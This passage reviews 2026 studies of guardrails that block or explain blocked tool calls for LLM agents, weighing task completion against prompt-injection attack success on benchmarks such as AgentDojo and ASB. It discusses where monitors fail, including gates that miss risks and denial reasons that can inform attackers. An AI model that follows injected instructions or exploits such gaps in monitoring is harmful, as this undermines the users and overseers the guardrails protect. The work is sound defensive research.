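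The detectors differed slightly because LlamaFirewall also ran PromptGuard 2, a filter on incoming text, which could have ended some runs that TS-Guard would have allowed. But even without that filter, stopping couldn't have raised GPT-4o much above its unguarded rate of 26.9% on AgentDojo. Feedback reached 42.8%, so at least 16 points of its 22-point advantage must come from letting the agent continue. Qwen's 6-point advantage on the same test is less certain, because feedback barely exceeded the unguarded rate, and another table in the paper gives 41.7% instead of 42.7%.

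Feedback can work better than no guardrail because an unguarded agent often pursues the attacker's goal and neglects the user's. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o took an average of 6.4 steps per task without a guardrail and 3.8 with feedback. However, the feedback reports, roughly one per task, lengthened the agents' input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen.

How much stopping the agent reduces task completion also depends on when the alarm comes. A direct attack is visible before the agent has done anything, and stopping left only 3% to 4% of those tasks completed. An indirect attack arrives in a tool's result, after the agent has made at least one legitimate call. That may be why stopping reduced task completion so little on ASB's indirect attacks.

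On AgentHarm, where the users' requests are themselves harmful, stopping the agent led to refusals in about 97% of cases, and giving it feedback led to refusals in about 95%. A plain refusal was enough, as with harmful requests for text.

### Feedback from a poor detector

Mou and colleagues also ran the feedback loop with two other guardrail models, ShieldAgent and Safiron. GPT-4o completed 25% of AgentDojo tasks with feedback from ShieldAgent and 22% with feedback from Safiron, fewer than with no guardrail. Qwen completed about 26% with feedback from either, compared with 36.5% when the system used TS-Guard, a better detector, to stop runs.

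False alarms probably explain much of this. Based on published accuracy and recall, ShieldAgent flagged about 54% of safe calls in the recorded AgentDojo data, compared with 7% for TS-Guard. An agent warned about a safe call may abandon it, just as the models tested by Kumar and colleagues changed correct answers to wrong ones after false complaints. If a study's feedback arm had a much better detector than its stopping arm, the benefit of fewer false alarms could therefore be mistaken for a benefit of feedback.

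### When there is little to revise

Adding revision made no clear difference in Verma and colleagues' tool-call experiment, which used the same detector with and without it. They wrote 400 scenarios across financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. The agents used the same four models as the text experiment. One arm checked only the agent's text, another checked each proposed call, and a third checked each call and added revision of the plan after a block.

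| Arm | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average unsafe executions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check of the text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Check of the call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Check of the call, with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 71.3% |

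The paper's main result is a 33% fall in unsafe executions, from 10.6% to 7.1% (p = 0.007). Most of that fall came from the check, which lowered the rate to 7.7%. The further drop to 7.1% isn't statistically significant (p = 0.614).

The sample may also be smaller than reported. Verma and colleagues report 1,600 runs per arm, or 400 per model, but every rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 runs per model. A rate of 9.6% or 2.4% is impossible with 400 runs. The p-values also fit about 1,000 runs per arm better than 1,600. If this inference is right, the last step is a drop from 77 unsafe executions to 71, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse with revision to 2.9 points better. On GPT-5.3, there were two more unsafe executions with revision.

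Revision had little chance to help in this experiment. A blocked call does no harm, so revising it can't make it safer. Revision can only stop the agent from trying something else unsafe, or help it finish the legitimate task. Most of the danger came from calls the check let through. On the inferred counts, the check reduced unsafe executions from 106 to 77, and returning a report to the agent could not have corrected the ones the check missed.

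Revision also had almost no lost work to recover. Checking calls without revision left task completion at 70.8%, no lower than without a guardrail, and the check's false positive rate was 2.2%. The completion rates are uncertain because a figure caption gives 34% to 38% instead of about 70%. Both sets of rates are stable across the arms, so neither is evidence that revision saved many tasks.

For Claude, the choice of detector mattered more than revision. Checking its text reduced unsafe executions to 2.4%, compared with 6.0% for call checks with revision. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it also tends not to make the call. With the full system, unsafe executions fell from 21.5% to 10.5% in file and database work, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration.

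### Proceed, revise or refuse

A guardrail that only allows or blocks can't distinguish a hijacked task from a harmful one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a model called Tri-Guard to decide whether an agent should proceed, revise or refuse. In the gas bill example, Tri-Guard should let the agent make the £84 payment, tell it to revise the £900 transfer, and make it refuse if the user asks for help stealing from someone's account.

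When Tri-Guard sends a tool call back for revision, it includes an analysis of what the user wants, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, what the call would do, whether it fits the user's goal and what security risk it poses. The agent writes a new plan, and Tri-Guard checks it. After three failed attempts, the run ends without executing the call. Of 1,885 requests for revision, 93% led to a decision to proceed or refuse at the next check, and only 2.5% reached the three-attempt limit.

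To train Tri-Guard, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write this kind of analysis for recorded agent runs. Hijacked runs with a legitimate goal were labeled "revise", and runs with a harmful goal "refuse". The next table compares Tri-Guard with its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, in the same feedback loop, using averages for four agents on ASB.

| Guardrail | Direct attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under direct attack | Indirect attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under indirect attack |
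|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

The study has no arm that stops the run on Tri-Guard's verdict, so it doesn't directly separate the effect of the detector from that of the feedback. But agents with Tri-Guard completed 49 points more tasks than unguarded agents under direct attack and 31 points more under indirect attack. Stopping couldn't have produced those gains, because it can't raise task completion above the unguarded rate.

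The untrained model gives some idea of what a more cautious system would do. Agents guarded by it refused more than half of the attacked tasks, and it let fewer attacks through than Tri-Guard. Training made the guardrail let agents continue more often, and some of them then followed the injected instruction, which was still in their context. Compared with the untrained model, Tri-Guard gained about five completed tasks for each extra successful direct attack, and about 19 for each extra indirect one.

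How much an agent gains also depends on how easily attackers can mislead it. Under indirect attack, GPT-5.1 completed 70% of its tasks without a guardrail and 73% with Tri-Guard, which cut successful attacks from 27% to 11%. Under direct attack, Tri-Guard doubled task completion from 36% to 72%. Sun and colleagues regard direct attack as a stress test, because real attackers can rarely edit a user's request. For a strong agent facing realistic injections, the main benefit may be fewer successful attacks rather than more completed tasks.

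Agents using Tri-Guard still refuse some legitimate tasks. On AgentHarm's harmless requests, agents refused 12% to 19% of tasks with Tri-Guard and 0% to 4% without it. Tri-Guard also slows agents down. In a timing test with Qwen3-32B, it increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

### Conflicting results for the same system

ToolSafe preserved far fewer legitimate tasks in Sun and colleagues' tests than in Mou and colleagues' original study. Under indirect attack, an agent using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed 58% of its tasks without a guardrail but only 10% with ToolSafe. In the original study, feedback had slightly raised completion on ASB's indirect attacks for both agents.

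The two tests used different agents and attack wordings, and Sun and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent had made all the required calls. The format of the calls could also matter, because ToolSafe expects agents to write them as plain text in a fixed layout, whereas newer models use a built-in format for calling tools. Sun and colleagues left out GPT-5.1's results with ToolSafe because the software couldn't read most of the model's calls. The same problem may have affected the other agents to a lesser degree.

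In support of this explanation, Kimi's completion rate rose from 10% to 31% when it received TS-Guard's verdicts through the newer system, which reads built-in tool calls. The newer system also gives different instructions after a block, so the format may not explain the whole increase. Kimi's rate was still well below the 58% it reached without a guard, so TS-Guard's feedback did keep this agent from completing some legitimate work.

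### When stopping is unsafe

Ending the run isn't safe in a moving car, so ReGuard, a safety filter by Pandya and colleagues, supplies a safe action instead. The researchers don't report back to the agent in most of their tests, but they do examine whether a system needs something better than a block.

ReGuard is a small language model that learned by trial and error in simulators. Its training used a margin, *ℓ*, that measures how far the current state is from failure, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a situation *z* is

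*V*(*z*) = max over policies of [min over time of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*. In words, it is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure. A car ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything, but if it's too late to steer clear, its safety value is already negative. ReGuard is meant to intervene while a safe way out still exists.

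ReGuard and a flag-and-block guardrail modelled on Llama Guard were tested in simulated driving with three Llama agents of different sizes. Blocking had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. It didn't help the agents reach their destination more often than they did without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

The two guardrails used different detectors, so this comparison alone doesn't show that recovery beats blocking. The blocking detector had learned to flag only actions that would cause a crash at the next step. When the researchers added recovery policies to this detector, success barely improved. One of these policies reached the destination 82% of the time when it drove the whole route, so the main problem was that the detector raised the alarm too late.

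Checks on tool calls could fail in a similar way. If an agent deleted an old backup and then tried to overwrite the original file, a guardrail that checked each call separately might block only the second call. Revising that call could not restore the backup.

The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight carts. An agent had to remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o with no special training, while Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with five. The test did not include a comparison with blocking checkout, which would have kept every user within budget but prevented them from buying anything.

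The assistance test is closer to returning a blocked call. Llama 3.1 8B played a human driver and proposed steering actions, and ReGuard gave it written advice when an action looked dangerous. The share of drives that safely reached the destination rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%.

This test also had no blocking arm. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in its prompt, so it mostly had to decide when to speak and how to persuade the driver. Even so, the driver who wanted urgency still failed on 57% of drives. Some of those warnings may have come too late, but a correct report can also fail because the receiving model doesn't follow it.

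## Is it the explanation or the block that makes agents safer?

When a guardrail blocks a tool call and sends the agent an explanation, either the block or the explanation could make the agent safer. Two studies come close to separating these effects. In both, much of the safety seems to come from the block, while an accurate explanation mainly helps the agent finish its task. The pattern has exceptions, and one model also became less safe when it received useless explanations.

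### The same block, with and without a reason

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. A rule might require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before an exchange, or to look up a flight before cancelling it. LeanGuard allows a call only if a rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the check runs without error. If evidence is missing, it denies the call. The researchers proved that the software's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, so it never allows a call that the rules forbid, provided it receives accurate facts. The proof can't show that the rules themselves are right.

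Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms from τ²-bench. In one guarded arm, a denial told the agent only that the call had not run. In the other, it also named the rule the call had broken and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The bare denial is close to the revise-only control for text, since the agent can try again but doesn't learn what was wrong.

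| Outcome | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that a judge model flagged for breaking the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later corrected | None | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation added no measurable safety. The block had already reduced forbidden calls to zero, so adding an explanation couldn't reduce them further. The judge model also checked for policy breaches that the formal rules don't cover. It flagged slightly more runs with explanations than without, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

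The explanation helped agents correct their calls (p = 0.02). Agents repeated the same forbidden call 30% of the time after a bare denial, compared with 22% after an explained one. But even with an explanation, they corrected at most nine in ten of the denied actions. Some could not be corrected, because in 344 of the 1,613 policy denials the agent had already done what it was asking to do, or the policy ruled it out altogether. The agents had the written policy in their prompts, so a bare denial could lead them to reread it and find the problem themselves.

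The effect on task completion is less certain. Agents completed 28 more tasks with explanations than with bare denials, a gain of 2.0 percentage points that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Successful runs that included a corrected action rose from 25 to 35, so most of the 28 extra successes came from runs without one. In some of these, the agent may have wasted fewer steps on repeated calls. Others probably succeeded by chance, because each task ran only once per arm and the simulated customer's replies varied.

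The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% with bare denials to 71.2% with explanations. The two arms had different outcomes on 73 tasks, but on 51 of those neither arm had received a denial, so the explanations couldn't have caused those differences. Sankar and colleagues report this breakdown only for the model whose result got worse. The gains of 2.2 to 5.8 points for the four smaller models could include just as much noise.

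### Letting a prover write the correction

Even with an explanation, the agent still has to find a permitted call. Because LeanGuard's rules are formal, a theorem prover can search for one instead. Suppose an agent has spent £60 of a £100 budget and proposes to spend another £70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the prover can suggest £40 and prove that the rules permit it. The search tries up to 32 edits that preserve the user's intention and returns the first one it can prove is permitted.

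The researchers ran this search on the recorded denials after the experiment ended. Editing the call's values could address only 252 of the 1,613 denials, since the others needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. The prover repaired 88 of the 252, usually in about two milliseconds, and 64 of the 88 repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method.

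The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task completion is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call without help, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but an agent that can find the right call is probably better at the rest of the task too. A proof shows that the rules permit a call, but not that the customer wants it. Someone who asked for a refund to a gift card might prefer to keep the item if the money can only go back to their bank card.

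Stronger agents may have less use for this kind of repair. The 27-billion-parameter model accounted for only six of the 252 denials, and the prover repaired none of them.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

LeanGuard has no arm in which the agent receives an explanation but can make the call anyway. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using a *world model*, here a language model that forecasts an action's consequences and risk. By default, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster.

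The comparison has three settings: no prediction, optional advice and an enforced check. With optional advice, the agent may request a forecast and may ignore it. With an enforced check, the system forecasts the result of each eligible action before it runs. A *gate* then allows the action or returns it to the agent with the forecast, and the system checks any revised action again.

The experiments used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit covers digital workflows, and its safety score measures how well an agent stays within limits on tools, data and information sharing. IS-Bench covers simulated household tasks, and its "safe success" is the share of runs in which the benchmark confirmed that the agent completed the task safely. All figures are out of 100.

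| Agent | Setting | Workflows: safety | Workflows: completion | Household: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| | Enforced check | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | Optional advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
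| | Enforced check | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | Optional advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | Enforced check | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | Optional advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
| | Enforced check | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

In the workflows, enforcement raised the safety score for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though three of them completed less of their work. Optional advice lowered the safety score for Qwen and GLM. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Qwen's score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three baselines, so GLM's loss of 1.9 points with advice isn't convincing. Qwen's loss is better supported, because its score also fell by 4.8 and 5.9 points when other models supplied the advice.

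In the household results, enforcement raised safe success by 12.6 points for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success was 5.5 points lower with optional advice than without it, although the agent never asked for any. That drop must be due to either chance or the mere offer of advice, so the smaller changes in the last column deserve little weight.

Advice may have done so little partly because agents rarely requested it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and at most 16% of household runs. Under enforcement, agents always receive a forecast and can't ignore it, so the advantage over advice can't all be credited to the block. A fourth setting, in which the agent always receives a forecast but can ignore it, would separate the two effects.

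Advice can also give an agent false confidence. In one workflow, the agent asked for a forecast before submitting a compliance report, because it couldn't undo the submission. The forecast put the risk at zero, so the agent submitted the report as drafted, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In separate tests, Zhao and colleagues found that forecasting models could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, especially those several steps ahead.

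Enforcement also used an average of about 850,000 tokens per workflow task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without predictions. On household tasks it used 3.2 times as many tokens as without predictions. Each revised action needs a new forecast, and the model has to reread the task history each time. Optional advice roughly doubled token use in the workflows but added only 2% in the household tasks, where agents seldom asked for it.

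### What happened when the explanations were wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a forecast by altering that content in five ways while keeping the enforced check. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report containing people's personal details, and the true forecast includes an instruction to remove them first.

| Alteration | What the agent receives instead | Verdict (risky or not) | Risk score |
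|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No explanation or advice | Kept | Removed |
| Irrelevant | "This workspace contains several folders and documents." | Kept | Removed |
| Filler | Uninformative text of about the same length | Kept | Removed |
| Corrupt | "Remove k7Qm9 before p4X2" | Kept | Kept |
| Full inversion | Advice that the agent may publish the report | Reversed | Moved across the threshold |

The system alters the forecast before it reaches the gate, so some alterations can change the block as well as the explanation. Full inversion does change the block, because the gate then allows what the forecaster rated risky and blocks what it rated safe. The empty, irrelevant and filler versions keep the verdict but remove the score. In at least one run, the gate compared that score with a threshold of 0.7, and the researchers don't explain how the gate works without a score. Only the corrupt version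 keeps both the verdict and the score, so it is the best test of the explanation alone.

The next table gives workflow results for three agents. "Higher" and "lower" are relative to the true forecast. In the last row, the system ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened.

| Feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
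|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Full inversion | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

Inversion, which made the gate block the actions that the forecaster rated safe, produced the highest safety scores but almost no finished work. The blocked actions probably included most of what the agents needed to do. Agents that do very little break few rules, so these results don't show whether the explanation matters.

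The same effect may explain Qwen's result with irrelevant text. Its safety score was 3.46 points higher than with true explanations, but its completion score was 10.49 points lower, so it may have broken fewer rules because it did less. The missing risk score could also have changed what the gate blocked. The result shows that a guarded agent can keep a high safety score without a useful explanation, but not that useless explanations make agents safer.

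Empty and filler feedback were meant to test whether agents respond to the presence or length of the text rather than its meaning. On GLM, empty feedback raised safety and lowered completion, as irrelevant text did. Each of these alterations lowered both scores on Gemini. Filler might have helped explain this difference, but it has the same weakness as the other two alterations because it also removes the risk score.

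When the explanation was corrupted but the gate had the same information as before, GLM again became safer and completed less of its work, while Gemini got worse on both measures. A readable explanation therefore seems to have contributed to Gemini's safety. This is plausible even when the block works well, because a blocked agent will try something else, and the gate may miss the danger in the new action. An agent that knows why its first attempt failed is more likely to choose a safe alternative.

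The trial runs also helped Gemini most, raising its safety score 10.2 points above its score with the true forecast. They gave better information to both the gate and the agent, so better blocking could explain the gain. Qwen and GLM were no safer with trial runs than with forecasts.

The experiment would isolate the effect of the explanation much better if the gate decided using the original forecast and the system then altered only the text it sends to the agent. Comparing safety among runs that completed the same amount of work would also prevent inactivity from counting as a success.

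### How far the block explains the results

Both studies are consistent with the idea that the block provides much of the safety and an accurate explanation helps the agent finish. In LeanGuard, the bare denial accounted for the entire reduction in forbidden calls, and naming the failed rule led to more corrections. In the workflows, enforcement improved safety more reliably than advice did, and irrelevant explanations reduced completion for all three agents tested. ToolSafe's results are similar, since agents completed more tasks when given feedback than when stopped, but attacks were no less successful.

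The claim about finishing the task holds more consistently than the claim about safety, although LeanGuard's gain in completed tasks could be chance. Gemini is a clear exception to the safety claim, which also depends on how good the block is. LeanGuard enforces exact rules, whereas a gate that relies on forecasts can give different results for the same danger.

In one household task, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the agent tried to follow the forecast's advice to switch off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow it. The strip was still on when the agent proposed pouring again, yet the forecaster lowered its risk estimate to 0.45. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the run failed its safety check. A second block would have prevented the failure, which happened even though the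 first explanation was correct and the agent tried to follow it.

Even a perfect block on tool calls can't stop harm that doesn't involve a tool call. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard with feedback against attacks on agents in seven fields, including medicine and finance. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, so preventing it requires a separate check on the text.

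### Whether to give the agent a reason

A developer could instead focus on blocking more accurately and tell the agent little or nothing about why an action was blocked. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much better blocking decisions can achieve. They trained a small guard model on pairs of agent runs that are identical up to a risky step, where one run takes an unsafe action and the other a safe one. During training, they gave extra weight to either safe or unsafe actions, whichever the guard was judging less accurately.

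| Test | Guard | Attack success or malicious score | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 25.1 | 89.7 |
| | StepGuard | 1.2 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn (changing environments) | None | 21.2 | 73.3 |
| | StepGuard | 9.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | None | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| | StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8 |

The extra weighting mainly reduced false alarms. Compared with the same training without it, task completion rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each. Those gains are larger than the 2.0 points that explanations added in LeanGuard, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. With fewer false alarms, agents need help recovering from them less often. StepGuard takes up only about 7% of the total task time on AgentDojo.

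Accurate blocking isn't always enough. Agents guarded by StepGuard had a completion rate 18 points lower on AgentHarm's harmless tasks than unguarded agents. Explanations might have recovered some of that loss, but Zheng and colleagues varied only the guard, so their comparison can't show whether they would. They acknowledge that anyone deploying StepGuard still needs a policy for revising blocked actions.

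Giving reasons may also weaken security. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORK* that detailed reasons can inform an adversary who can read them.

The right amount of detail in a denial message probably depends on whether the agent can act on it. In LeanGuard's tests, 79% of policy denials had a possible remedy, such as asking for the customer's approval or looking up an account first, and naming the missing step gives the agent a way to continue. For the other 21%, a short message that the action is already complete, or that no version of it is allowed, would be more useful than a hint that encourages another attempt.
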